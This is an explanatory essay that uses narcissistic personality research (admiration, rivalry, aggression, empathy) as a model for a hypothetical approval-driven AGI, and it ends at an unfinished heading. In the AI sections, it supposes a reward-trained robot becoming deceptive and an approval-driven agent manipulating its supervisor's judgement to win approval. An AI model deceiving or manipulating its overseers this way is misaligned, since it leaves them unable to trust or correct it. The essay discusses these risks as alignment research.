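# Narcissistic personality as a template for approval-driven AGI

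## What is an approval-driven AGI, and why compare it with narcissistic personality?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. An approval-driven agent pursues other people's approval as an end in itself, whether or not those people benefit. An approval-driven AGI would be an AGI whose designers had given it this motive, on purpose or by accident. Nobody has built one, so the closest available comparison is people with narcissistic personality, who depend on admiration and show reduced concern for others' feelings.

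Two financial advisers illustrate the difference. Felix wants his client to be pleased with him, while Nora wants hers to do well. For years nobody can tell them apart, because both return calls the same day, explain their fees and remember the names of their clients' children. Then each client excitedly proposes putting her retirement savings into her brother's restaurant. Nora tells her client that it is a bad idea and accepts her displeasure. Felix knows as much about restaurants as Nora does, but he admires his client's nerve and helps with the paperwork, and she goes home happier than Nora's client.

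In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the psychologist Batson (2009) puts the distinction in terms of ultimate goals. He hypothesizes that empathic concern, the sympathy or tenderness people feel for someone in need, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. An old, cynical view is that people only ever help others to benefit themselves. Whichever view is right about people in general, the distinction separates the advisers. Felix served his client's welfare (how well her life actually goes, not how pleased she is with him) only as a means, and he dropped it once he had an easier way to please her.

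### The reward function

The question of which adviser an AGI would resemble comes from work on "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that learns and plans as the human brain does. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) describes the brain as running a kind of model-based reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner acts, receives a score for what happens, and shifts towards whatever scored well. "Model-based" means that it also learns a model of the world and tries out plans in that model before acting. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. In humans, Byrnes argues, it centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it makes pain count as bad and eating when hungry count as good. In a brain-like AGI, the source code would have a slot for the reward function, and the programmers would have to fill it.

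On this view, nothing else in the system supplies motives. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would never come to care about justice. Byrnes thinks an AGI with the wrong code in the slot would end up callously indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows what the right code is.

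So Byrnes looks at humans, the one kind of general intelligence that sometimes cares about others. He wants to understand human social drives well enough to borrow from them without copying them whole. In the discussion under Byrnes (2026), *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he compares this with the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that did not look like one. Byrnes expects AGI to come from algorithms of this sort and not from large language models, which get much of their behaviour by imitating human text. The comparison with narcissism doesn't depend on that forecast, because developers train language models on people's approval too.

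### Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses "reward" to mean a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese triggers rewards in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. Desires are learned. Whatever the animal was thinking about just before a reward comes to seem good, and it continues to seem good only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Programmers would therefore write an AGI's reward function, and the AGI would learn its own desires from the resulting rewards.

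Byrnes proposes two innate rewards that matter for the advisers. *Sympathy Reward* is positive when people we value seem to feel good, whatever they think of us, and negative when they seem to suffer. *Approval Reward* is positive when people we value seem to feel good about us, and negative when they seem displeased. A thought alone can trigger either reward. For example, someone who realises an hour later that an important person's puzzling remark was a compliment gets the Approval Reward at that moment, even if alone.

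In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) argues that Approval Reward leads people to seek credit and avoid blame, but also to take pride in following a norm when no one is watching. He regards it as a large part of why most people are not ruthless.

Sympathy Reward is also different from caring about welfare, because it responds to how the other person *seems* to feel. *Social drives 1* notes that someone can escape a friend's suffering by looking away or deciding that the friend is fine, and can cheer a person up today in a way that leaves her worse off next year. Taken alone, the reward even gives people some motivation to force the unhappy into machines that feed them pleasant experiences. Byrnes attributes most of people's resistance to that idea to Approval Reward. Nora lets her client leave unhappy, so her motivation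 must concern the client's life in ten years' time, which a response to visible feelings alone would not take into account.

### The proposed circuit

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, derives both rewards from a single brain circuit, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit". Inborn detectors for things like faces, voices and gaits switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". The signal briefly pulls attention away from the state of one's own body, so any feeling that comes to mind at that moment comes from the thought of the other person. For example, when someone sees a colleague slumped over her desk, the thought of her brings stress to mind. Parts of the brain that learned what stress and pleasure are from the observer's own experience then respond to hers. The whole process takes a fraction of a second and yields a crude estimate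 of whether the other person feels good or bad.

What the estimate does next depends on two other quantities. One is a setting for friend or enemy, which fixes the sign: a friend's pleasure is rewarding, while an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant and an enemy's pain is welcome. The other is bodily arousal, the momentary jolt that comes with noticing someone who matters, which fixes the strength. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but the boss's frown lands harder. As a rough formula, which flattens a good deal of detail:

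reward ≈ (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × arousal × how good the other person seems to feel

Nothing in this formula refers to oneself, but Byrnes explains how a wish for approval could still arise from when the circuit fires. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you or walks up and says "hey", which is when that person is thinking about you. If you get most of your reward at such moments, you will learn to want people to feel good about you more than you want them to feel good.

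This also explains how one drive could be stronger than the other in the same person. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a figure at the edge of her vision or a voice across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact and to people addressing her. She has the same circuit as everyone else, but because different occasions trigger it, she would end up with a strong drive for admiration relative to her compassion.

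All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes writes that his confidence falls as the essay goes on, and he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know where the friend-or-enemy neurons are. Readers commenting on *Social drives 1* questioned the friend-or-enemy distinction, pointing out that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier or admire a rival they dislike. Byrnes has suggested elsewhere that the setting can flip back and forth as attention moves between aspects of a person. That may be true, but if the setting changes so easily, it can be used to explain almost any reaction after the fact.

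Researchers disagree about whether empathy needs a dedicated brain circuit. Beren Millidge thinks it doesn't, and that feeling others' emotions as one's own results from the way brains learn to predict reward. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily attach different feelings to things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, an AGI might develop some sympathy that nobody wrote into it. But the two rewards can be defined without the circuit, so a programmer could try to write either one into an AGI even if the brain turned out to work quite differently.

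### Four kinds of agent

Each reward can be strong or weak, which gives four combinations. (Byrnes has a two-by-two table of his own, but he divides cases by friend or enemy and by whether the other person is thinking about oneself.)

| | **Sympathy Reward strong** | **Sympathy Reward weak or absent** |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval Reward strong** | Wants people to feel good and also to think well of it. Most human beings. | Wants people to think well of it, and otherwise cares little how they feel. Felix, the approval-driven agent and, provisionally, narcissistic personality. |
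| **Approval Reward weak or absent** | Wants people to feel good, with or without thanks, and perhaps over their objections. | Wants neither. Treats people as it would treat any other mechanism in its surroundings. |

Byrnes expects an AGI built on reinforcement learning to land in the bottom right by default. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, such a system will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers put one in, and they don't yet know how. Someone would have to choose to build an AGI in the top right, but they might make that choice carelessly because a system can record within seconds whether a user is pleased. Finding out whether the user's life went better may take years, and people will argue about the answer.

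Narcissism is of interest because in most people the two rewards work together, which makes it hard to see what a wish for approval does without much sympathy. Narcissistic personality disorder (NPD) is the clinical diagnosis for a lasting pattern of grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy. Trait narcissism is a matter of degree, and questionnaires measure it in the general population. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All* surveys the trait research and cautions that a high score does not amount to a diagnosis. Scientific American's *What Is Narcissism?* gives an estimate that up to 6 percent of the US population have NPD at some time in their lives. Some of these people are grandiose and others are self-loathing.

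The case for putting narcissism in the top right cell is straightforward but incomplete. The Association for Psychological Science describes narcissism as a stable cluster of behaviours in pursuit of social status, and quotes researchers who concluded that it benefits the self but harms other people in the long term. But the table sorts agents by what rewards them, not by what they pursue, and *Tuned out, not drawn in* (Zhou, Angus and colleagues, 2026) reports *blunted* neural sensitivity to social reward in narcissism. We would expect the opposite if narcissistic people simply found approval more rewarding, or if, as Byrnes guesses, NPD begins with an unusually strong bodily reaction to other people's attention. Perhaps people who get less from each compliment look for more of them. That would explain the same behaviour by a different mechanism, and the mechanism matters more to anyone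 designing a reward function.

### Signals, wants and behaviour

Talk about AI and approval slides easily between how developers score a system, what the system wants, and what it does.

A developer who trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly is using approval as a training signal, but the resulting model may not want approval. It may only have picked up a habit that scored well, such as a cheerful opening line, or it may want something close to what the developer had in mind but not the same. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He predicts that the robot would come to want people to *notice* it following the rules, rather than to value rule-following itself, and that it would be ruthless and deceptive underneath. This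 is only a thought experiment, but it illustrates how much his Approval Reward differs from a button or a star rating. A button press depends on what somebody saw the robot do, while Approval Reward responds to the agent's own thoughts, so a plan to cheat can feel shameful before the agent acts on it. Two AGIs "rewarded for approval" in these different senses could turn out very differently.

Wanting approval does not commit an agent to every method of getting it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he is reluctant to trick Hugh into thinking him honest, even if he is sure the trick would work. He judges the plan by imagining what Hugh would think of it now, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled, even though the real Hugh would later be impressed. Byrnes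 allows that other motives may outweigh this one. He offers Alex as a human parallel to the "approval-directed agent" of Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, which would do only what its human supervisors would want it to do. An approval-directed agent tests its plans against the supervisor's current judgement, and so rejects a plan to manipulate the supervisor. Despite the similar name, an approval-driven agent has no such test built in, so it may try to manipulate the supervisor's judgement to get approval.

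Behaviour can win approval even when approval isn't the goal. Nora's clients often thank her, and a swindler flatters people for money. A chatbot's flattery doesn't show whether it is seeking its users' good opinion, seeking something else, or not seeking anything. Cases like the restaurant, where telling the truth loses approval, will distinguish Nora from Felix, but not Felix from a man who only wanted the commission.

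## What does admiration do for people with narcissistic personality?

People with different personality disorders can exploit others in much the same way, so clinicians have to consider motive when making a diagnosis. In the Merck Manual for doctors entry *Narcissistic Personality Disorder (NPD)*, Zimmerman writes that people with antisocial personality disorder exploit others for material gain, while people with NPD do it to maintain their self-esteem. Motive also separates NPD from histrionic personality disorder. People with either disorder seek attention, but those with NPD disdain doing anything cute or silly to get it, because they want people to admire them.

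On this account, admiration keeps self-esteem up. That is easier to show for some narcissistic people than for others.

### The diagnosis

DSM-5-TR, the current edition of the standard American diagnostic manual, lists nine signs of NPD. A diagnosis requires at least five, beginning by early adulthood. The signs are an inflated sense of one's importance; fantasies of unlimited success, power, brilliance, beauty or ideal love; a belief that one is special and belongs with special people; a need for excessive admiration; entitlement; exploiting others; lack of empathy; envy, or a belief that others are envious; and arrogance. The American Psychiatric Association's *What Is Narcissistic Personality Disorder?* (2024) adds that such traits amount to a disorder only when they are inflexible and lasting and cause real impairment or distress. It puts the prevalence of NPD at 1 to 2 percent of the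 US population, well below the estimate of up to 6 percent given earlier.

Because any five signs are enough for a diagnosis, someone can have NPD without needing excessive admiration, or without lacking empathy. Only 99 of the 256 possible combinations of five or more signs include both the need for admiration and the lack of empathy. Some combinations are surely much more common than others, but meeting the checklist alone doesn't guarantee that a person belongs in the same cell of the earlier table as Felix.

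Clinicians treat the need for admiration as central to narcissistic personality disorder. Gori and Topino (2025), in *DSM-5-TR Criteria and Domains for Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, asked 376 psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists how important each sign is to the diagnosis, then analyzed which ratings went together. The signs fell into two groups, one about the self, such as grandiosity and entitlement, and one about dealings with people, such as exploitation and lack of empathy. Need for admiration linked the two groups and had the strongest connections overall. However, the study measured clinicians' opinions and did not examine patients.

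The manual's second definition, the "alternative model", describes how the person's sense of self and relationships work. It requires at least moderate impairment in two of four areas, along with grandiosity and attention seeking. In *identity*, the person relies too much on other people for self-definition and self-esteem, and their emotions rise and fall with that self-esteem. In *self-direction*, the person sets goals based on what will gain approval, often without being aware of their own motives. In *empathy*, the person has trouble recognising others' feelings and needs, yet attends closely to their reactions, "but only if perceived as relevant to self". In *intimacy*, relationships are largely superficial and exist to regulate self-esteem.

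This wording fits an approval-driven agent much more closely than the checklist does. Felix would notice at once if his client's smile faded at something he said, but might not notice that she had come in on crutches. *Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Schalkwijk, Luyten and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who spent a weekend feeling useless and depressed because she kept trying to help her friends and none of them needed her.

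Caligor, Levy and Yeomans (2015), in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder: Diagnostic and Clinical Challenges*, think that patients with the disorder share a fragile sense of self, which holds together only as long as they can see themselves as exceptional. The facts often contradict that view, so they need other people to keep confirming it. Admiration would then support their idea of who they are as well as their good opinion of themselves. The theory also explains their discomfort with closeness, since anyone they get to know well will turn out to have qualities they lack. However, it comes from psychotherapy and rests more on cases than on experiments. By 2015, no randomised trial had tested any treatment for the disorder, which had nearly been dropped from the diagnostic manual for lack of research.

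### Grandiose and vulnerable narcissism

Caligor and colleagues describe four patients with the diagnosis who seem at first to have little in common. Mr. A, a successful entrepreneur of 42, likes parties, where he tends to be the centre of attention. Throughout his marriage he has supported a series of lovers, dropping and replacing each one, and he thinks this has had no effect on his relationship with his wife. Mr. C is 29, works part-time in data entry, and is isolated and easily slighted. He describes his mood as miserable and thinks of himself as defective, but he also resents others for not recognising all he has to offer.

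Mr. A's narcissism is grandiose, the confident and self-promoting form. Mr. C's is vulnerable, the insecure form, in which people are easily hurt and mostly hide their sense of superiority. *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* (Jauk and Kanske, 2021) reviews research on both forms and finds that they share a core of self-importance and entitlement. The two traits are uncorrelated in the general population, although they may blend in people who are very grandiose. Many patients move between the two states as their circumstances change.

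People high in grandiose narcissism report discomfort when they fail to achieve something, but not when others reject them. Those high in vulnerable narcissism mind rejection more than failure. If both groups need admiration, they seem to need it for different reasons or to need different kinds.

Krizan and Johar (2015) point out in *Narcissistic Rage Revisited* that the questionnaire most psychologists use, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, measures only grandiosity, and that the diagnostic criteria also leave out vulnerable symptoms. Therapists rarely see people like Mr. A, who tend to seek treatment only in a crisis or when someone close to them insists. So the experiments are mostly about confident people from the general population, while the case reports are mostly about people who are doing badly.

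### The admiration and rivalry model

Back, Küfner and colleagues (2013), in *Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry*, proposed a model of grandiose narcissism to explain how the same people can be both charming and hostile. In this model, narcissistic people want to maintain a grandiose self, which takes much more upkeep than the positive self-view most people want. They use two strategies to maintain it. Admiration means winning praise by self-promotion, and rivalry means defending one's status by putting others down.

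| | **Admiration** | **Rivalry** |
|---|---|---|
| **What the person wants** | To be unique | To be superior to rivals |
| **What the person thinks** | Fantasies of their own greatness | Other people are worth little |
| **How the person behaves** | Self-assured, expressive, charming | Annoyed, hostile, insensitive |
| **How others respond** | Praise, interest, status | Criticism, rejection, distrust |
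| **What the response does** | Boosts the ego, which encourages more self-promotion | Feels like an attack, which encourages more hostility |

Each strategy runs in a loop. Suppose a man joins a new firm and tells a good story at lunch. His colleagues laugh, he concludes that they find him remarkable, and the next day he tells two. Then a colleague tells a better one. He feels that she has taken something from him, decides that she is a fool and makes a cutting remark about her work. She stops inviting him to lunch, which he takes as proof that she was against him from the start. Throughout, he compares the self he wants to be with the one he sees in other people's responses, and feels pride when they match and something like shame when they don't. None of this has to be conscious. Back and colleagues expect self-promotion to work best among new acquaintances, and the harm from rivalry to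 come later, when people know him better.

An agent that only learned to repeat whatever won approval would acquire the first loop but not the second. The man's cutting remark loses him approval, so such an agent should stop making remarks like it. In the model, the man persists because he is also defending his self-image, and criticism makes that defence seem more urgent. Rivalry therefore depends on something besides a reward for approval.

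Back and colleagues wrote an 18-item questionnaire to measure the two strategies, with statements such as "I will someday be famous" and "I want my rivals to fail". Among 953 people who filled it in online, scores for admiration and rivalry correlated at .43, so the two often go together but are distinct. Scores were fairly stable over five weeks in a sample of 93 students. A friend or relative also rated each of 96 participants. These ratings agreed with the participants' own more closely on admiration (.51) than on rivalry (.27), and did not reliably agree on aggressiveness. Either rivalry is harder for others to see or people are less frank about it.

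Most of the evidence in the paper's seven studies concerns whether the two traits are distinct and predict different behaviour. Testing whether praise drives one loop and criticism the other requires tracking people's self-esteem over time, because the claim is about the order of events.

### Does self-esteem rise and fall with admiration?

Being admired and being liked don't always go together, since people can admire an accomplished rival they dislike. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) studied the two separately in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, using "status" for being respected and admired and "inclusion" for being liked and accepted. In surveys of 940 and 627 people, both were associated with higher self-esteem, but only status was associated with higher narcissism. In two experiments, with 104 and 259 participants, they gave people social feedback that varied status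 and inclusion independently. Higher status raised both self-esteem and narcissism, measured as a passing state, while higher inclusion raised only self-esteem.

Either a friend's affection or a stranger's awe could trigger Approval Reward, but narcissism seems to be linked to the awe. Some narcissistic patients find affection unpleasant. One told a therapist, "When you are so kind to me, I want to hit you!" Schalkwijk and colleagues explain that kindness can humiliate such a patient by reminding them that they need help.

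The experiments show that admiration makes ordinary people briefly more narcissistic, but not that narcissistic people's self-esteem depends on admiration. Geukes, Nestler and colleagues (2017) come closer to testing that in *Puffed up but shaky selves*. They combined one laboratory study with two field studies, 596 people in all, and measured participants' self-esteem repeatedly, from moment to moment, day to day or week to week. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's average self-esteem and how much it fluctuated, and to relate both measures to admiration and rivalry.

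People higher in narcissism overall had higher but more variable self-esteem, which reflected a mixture of two patterns. People high in admiration had high and fairly steady self-esteem. People high in rivalry had rather low self-esteem that fluctuated, with larger drops from one measurement to the next, especially after they felt left out. The Conversation's *Self esteem among narcissists is puffed up but shaky* describes these drops as happening on days when they felt less liked by their peers. In *Translating trait to state assessment*, the same person also had higher self-esteem in moments of admiration and lower self-esteem in moments of rivalry.

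These findings fit poorly with the idea that narcissistic people need a constant supply of praise. The people who court admiration most have the steadiest self-esteem. Perhaps they are good enough at getting admiration that they seldom run short, or perhaps they depend on it less than clinicians suppose. Either would produce steady self-esteem, so telling them apart would require cutting off the admiration for a while. The people whose self-esteem does follow others' responses are those high in rivalry. Their self-esteem falls when they feel excluded, which Mahadevan and colleagues describe as a loss of inclusion, not status. Scharbert also reports, in *Are the narcissists you know happy and emotionally healthy and stable?*, that narcissistic people's emotional states do not fluctuate more strongly or more often than other people's. The alternative model, in which emotions follow self-esteem,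 may describe patients better than it describes people with high questionnaire scores.

The case for dependence is stronger for vulnerable narcissism. Zeigler-Hill, Clark and Pickard (2008), in *Narcissistic Subtypes and Contingent Self-Esteem*, studied the areas of life on which people base their self-worth. People higher in vulnerable narcissism had self-worth that depended on how things went in a wider range of areas. For grandiose narcissism, self-worth depended more on some areas and less on others.

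But grandiose people may not report their own reactions accurately. Jauk and Kanske reviewed 34 neuroscience studies and found that people high in grandiose narcissism are more alert to ego threats and show stronger stress responses after them, though they don't commonly report either. A stress response to a threat is not the same as a need for praise. Together with the blunted neural response to social reward that Zhou and colleagues found, however, these findings suggest that grandiose people may care less about the pleasure of admiration than about the danger of losing their standing. That would fit most of the results above, though no single study tests it directly. Only two of the reviewed studies measured vulnerable narcissism separately, so the most useful comparison, between grandiose and vulnerable narcissism, is largely missing.

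### Imagined admirers

For people with narcissistic personality, admiration can be imaginary. One patient told Schalkwijk and colleagues that he had solved global warming and that publishing the solution would win him universal admiration. He had not written the solution down, but explained that it was all in his mind and he would write it up when he felt the time had come. Schalkwijk and colleagues conclude from cases like his that a patient can experience approval with no connection to reality, and that admiration can serve its purpose without anyone expressing it. They add that clinicians easily overlook this because a person who feels exceptional in private may keep a low profile and ask for nothing.

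Insincere admiration can work too, as long as the person believes it. Another of their patients ended his marriage after discovering that his wife had faked her orgasms for years. Her pretence had evidently sustained his image of himself as a great lover, which collapsed when he found out.

Approval Reward, as Byrnes describes it, could produce both cases, because a thought is enough to trigger it. But if imagination is enough, it is unclear why anyone tries to impress real people. Imagined admirers may be a poor substitute. Mr. C imagines his employer publicly acknowledging his special talents and promoting him, and he is miserable. Ms. D, a fourth patient of Caligor and colleagues, thinks of herself as a gifted but unrecognised author and has written almost nothing. She had spent ten years in treatment for depression. Mr. A gets his admiration from actual people and functions well, at least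 for now. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and Mr. C and Ms. D have plenty of other reasons to be unhappy. But the observation that imagined admirers can serve as well as real ones also comes from clinical work, and nobody seems to have compared the two in an experiment.

### What happens when admiration is withheld?

Zimmerman writes that criticism and failure leave people with NPD feeling humiliated and defeated. They may respond with rage, contempt, or a vicious counterattack. They may also withdraw, or outwardly accept the situation while protecting their sense of importance. Some avoid situations in which they could fail. According to the American Psychiatric Association, they may also react with an appearance of humility that masks their grandiosity.

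One way to make criticism hurt less is to decide that the critic doesn't matter. Schalkwijk and colleagues draw on the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut, who thought that narcissistic patients use other people to support the self. When someone stops doing this, they lose all value to the patient, who writes them off as a loser. A therapist can lose value just as quickly. One patient asked whether his therapist was divorced and, if so, how the therapist could help with anyone else's relationship.

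The motive is not always so clear. Caligor and colleagues' remaining patient, Mr. B, came to an emergency department asking for Percocet, an opioid painkiller. He was ingratiating until the doctor said she would have to speak to his oral surgeon first, and then he began to insult and bully her. He could have been reacting to her not taking him at his word, or to her not giving him the drug.

Kjærvik and Bushman combined 437 studies of aggression, with 123,043 participants, in *The link between narcissism and aggression* (2021). They report their results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

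| | **Correlation with narcissism** | **Range of uncertainty** |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggression after provocation** | .29 | .23 to .36 |
| **Aggression without provocation** | .12 | .05 to .18 |
| **Aggression overall** | .26 | .24 to .28 |
| **Violence** | .23 | .18 to .27 |

Provocation includes being ignored as well as being insulted, according to Ohio State University's *Narcissism linked to aggression in review of 437 studies* (2021), so it is reasonably close to having admiration withheld. The link between narcissism and aggression is more than twice as strong with provocation as without it, but it is still modest. Narcissism accounts for about 8 percent of the differences in aggression after provocation and a little over 1 percent without it (the squares of the correlations). Most narcissistic people who feel slighted will not attack anyone, and many people who do attack are not narcissistic.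 Hurt pride can't be the whole explanation, because there is a small link even without provocation. Bushman told the university that people high in narcissism can also be "cold, deliberate and proactive" in their aggression.

The meta-analysis found the link for both grandiose and vulnerable narcissism, but Krizan and Johar think the two forms lead to aggression in different ways. Across four studies, vulnerable but not grandiose narcissism predicted anger, poor control of it, and aggression after provocation, including aggression displaced onto people who had not caused the offence. Distrust and angry brooding accounted for much of this pattern. In earlier research, grandiose people became aggressive when someone directly and publicly attacked their ability or status, but there was little sign that rage drove them. They also reported more calculated aggression, scheming against others or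 manipulating them to get ahead.

Krizan and Johar also question how researchers measure aggression. In many experiments, someone insults the participant, who then plays a competitive game against that person and can punish them with blasts of noise. Grandiose people are competitive and care about status, so they might turn up the volume to win, without being especially angry. The task would also miss anyone who takes criticism quietly and holds a grudge. Mr. C daydreams about his employer praising him, but also about humiliating his boss by displaying superior knowledge.

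## Do people with narcissistic personality lack empathy, or leave it unused?

Suppose Felix's client is secretly afraid to put her savings into the restaurant. Felix might not notice. He might notice and feel nothing, or he might share some of her fear without caring that she is afraid. People would say he lacked empathy in each case, but he would be lacking different things.

Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is responding emotionally to what the person feels. Empathic concern is caring about the person's distress and wanting it relieved. Burgmer, Weiss and Ohmann (2021) give the example of a friend who has failed an exam. Someone could understand that she is upset, become upset too, or feel compassion for her. Winning approval takes a good deal of cognitive empathy, because flattery has to suit the person, but it doesn't require affective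 empathy or empathic concern. If narcissistic people resemble Felix, they should read others well and feel little for them.

Few studies distinguish all three. Most count concern as part of affective empathy, and many rely on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire in which people describe their own empathy. Self-report is a poor way to study people who, as Jauk and Kanske note, tend to overestimate their social and emotional skills.

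### Patients with the diagnosis

Until about 2010, the claim that people with NPD lack empathy rested on clinical observation alone. *Lack of empathy in patients with narcissistic personality disorder* (Ritter, Dziobek and colleagues, 2010) tested it on 47 hospital patients with the diagnosis and 53 healthy people. To measure cognitive empathy, the study showed participants photographs of people in emotional situations and had them choose what each person was feeling from four options. After learning the right answer, participants rated from 0 to 9 how strongly they felt the same emotion (affective empathy) and how concerned they were for the person (empathic concern).

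The patients chose the right emotion as often as the healthy group did. But they rated their concern at 4.7 on average, compared with 5.8 in the healthy group, and their sharing of the emotion at 4.5, compared with 5.4. Misreading the photographs can't explain the lower ratings, because everyone already knew the correct emotions when they gave their ratings.

In a harder test, participants watched a 15-minute film about four people spending an evening together, which stopped 46 times for questions about what the characters felt, thought or intended. The patients averaged 30.8 correct answers and the healthy group 33.3, a statistically reliable difference. More than half of the patients also had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships. When Ritter and colleagues left those patients out, the difference was no longer reliable, and they concluded that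 cognitive empathy is largely unaffected in NPD. However, the remaining 22 patients averaged 31.1, so the gap had barely narrowed, and there were too few of them to establish it statistically. The film is therefore weak evidence that their understanding was intact.

On the questionnaire, the patients reported about as much empathic concern as the healthy group, but less effort to see things from other people's point of view. The perspective-taking items all contain the words "I try to", so Ritter and colleagues read the low scores as a lack of motivation rather than ability. Clinicians' ratings of each patient's lack of empathy, made during the diagnosis, did not correlate with scores on either test.

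Seventy percent of the patients with narcissistic personality disorder had a mood disorder and over half took antidepressants, either of which might have dulled their responses to the photographs. A comparison group of 27 patients with borderline personality disorder also reported sharing others' emotions less and feeling less concern for them than healthy people did, so the shortfall is not unique to narcissism.

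### How large is the shortfall?

Greta Urbonaviciute and Erica Hepper combined 93 studies of narcissism and empathy, with 32,200 participants. Most of the studies measured narcissism as a matter of degree. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they explain that narcissistic people identify emotions in faces and video clips about as well as others do, but report feeling those emotions less.

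The size of the link between narcissism and empathy depends on how researchers measure empathy. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) provides a comparison for the questionnaire results. It pooled 14 studies, with 5,328 participants in total, on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical, scheming approach to other people). A negative correlation in the table means that more narcissistic people tend to have less empathy.

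| | **How researchers measured empathy** | **Affective empathy** | **Cognitive empathy** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grandiose narcissism** (Urbonaviciute and Hepper) | Behavioural tests | −.251 | −.052 (not reliable) |
| **Grandiose narcissism** (Urbonaviciute and Hepper) | Questionnaires | −.145 | −.085 |
| **Vulnerable narcissism** (Urbonaviciute and Hepper) | Questionnaires | −.105 | −.179 |
| **Narcissism** (Shukla and Upadhyay) | Questionnaires | −.134 | .061 (not reliable) |

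Even the largest of these correlations is small. Grandiose narcissism accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in affective empathy. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people in the more narcissistic half of the population will also be in the half with less affective empathy, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated. For cognitive empathy on behavioural tests, the figure is about 52. You can therefore infer a little from a high narcissism score about how much someone feels for others, but almost nothing about how well they read them, and many narcissistic people must read others badly.

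The "behavioural" tests of affective empathy also usually rely on self-report. A test of cognitive empathy has right answers, but these tests ask people how they feel while they look at a face. Some of the difference could come from narcissistic people being less willing to say that a stranger has moved them, or from other people exaggerating.

Psychopathy fits the picture of a cold manipulator better than narcissism does. In Shukla and Upadhyay's analysis, affective empathy correlated at −.347 with psychopathy and −.291 with Machiavellianism, and its correlation with narcissism was the weakest of the three. The studies of each trait also varied a good deal.

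Questionnaire studies disagree on whether narcissism goes with more or less cognitive empathy. The review *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* lists 21 positive correlations with narcissism and more than a dozen negative ones. One reason may be that people who think highly of themselves also think highly of their insight into others. Another is that a total narcissism score combines traits that need not go together. In their meta-analysis, *The relationship between narcissism and empathy*, Simard, Simard and colleagues (2023) separated assertive self-promotion, hostility towards others and insecurity, and found that each trait accounted for differences in empathy. Two people with the same total score could therefore differ in empathy because they have different mixtures of these traits.

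### Watching people describe pain

Recognising that someone is sad is easier than judging how sad they are. Shahri, Zabihzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the harder skill in *I understand your pain but I do not feel it*. They gave a 16-item questionnaire on grandiose narcissism to 611 students in Tehran and chose 44 who scored 10 or more and 43 who scored 2 or less. These students watched six videos of people describing real experiences of pain. Three described social pain: losing a father, being ignored by a best friend, and loneliness. The others described physical injuries, such as a torn knee ligament.

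Each speaker had rated their own sadness, anxiety, anger, hurt and happiness while telling the story. The students guessed those ratings, and the accuracy of their guesses measured their cognitive empathy. They then rated the emotions and pain they felt while watching (affective empathy) and their concern for the speaker (empathic concern).

| **Average score** | **High narcissism, physical pain** | **High narcissism, social pain** | **Low narcissism, physical pain** | **Low narcissism, social pain** |
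|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy about emotions, out of 40** | 22.9 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| **Own pain while watching** | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| **Concern for the speaker** | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

High and low scorers both judged the emotions of people in social pain more accurately than those of people in physical pain, and the difference was slightly larger for low scorers. Low scorers also felt more concern for someone who had lost a father than for someone who had hurt a knee, while high scorers felt about the same for both. High scorers' concern therefore fell furthest behind low scorers' in the social pain videos, which Shahri and colleagues find paradoxical, given that high scorers read emotions more accurately in those videos. But narcissism isn't needed to explain the greater accuracy, because low scorers showed it too.

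The paper's title also makes the high scorers' understanding sound better than it was. They were less accurate about emotions overall, for both kinds of pain. This difference was small and only just statistically reliable, and the groups did not differ reliably in judging how much pain the speaker was in. Still, the difference in accuracy about emotions counts against the simple view that narcissistic people understand others perfectly well and merely fail to care.

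The comparison probably makes narcissism look more important than it is. It includes only very high and very low scorers, and the difference would be smaller across all 611 students. Two-thirds of the high scorers were men and about 70 percent of the low scorers were women, and women generally responded more to social pain. Shahri and colleagues found no sign that narcissism worked differently in men and women, but that doesn't establish how much of the gap would remain if both groups had the same proportion of women.

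Shahri and colleagues offer two explanations for the muted response to social pain. High scorers may push the feeling away because it threatens their self-image, in which case they have the capacity for empathy but avoid using it. Or rejection may trouble them so little in their own lives that they have little feeling to push away. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, or rule out that high scorers were paying less attention.

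### Can instructions restore empathy?

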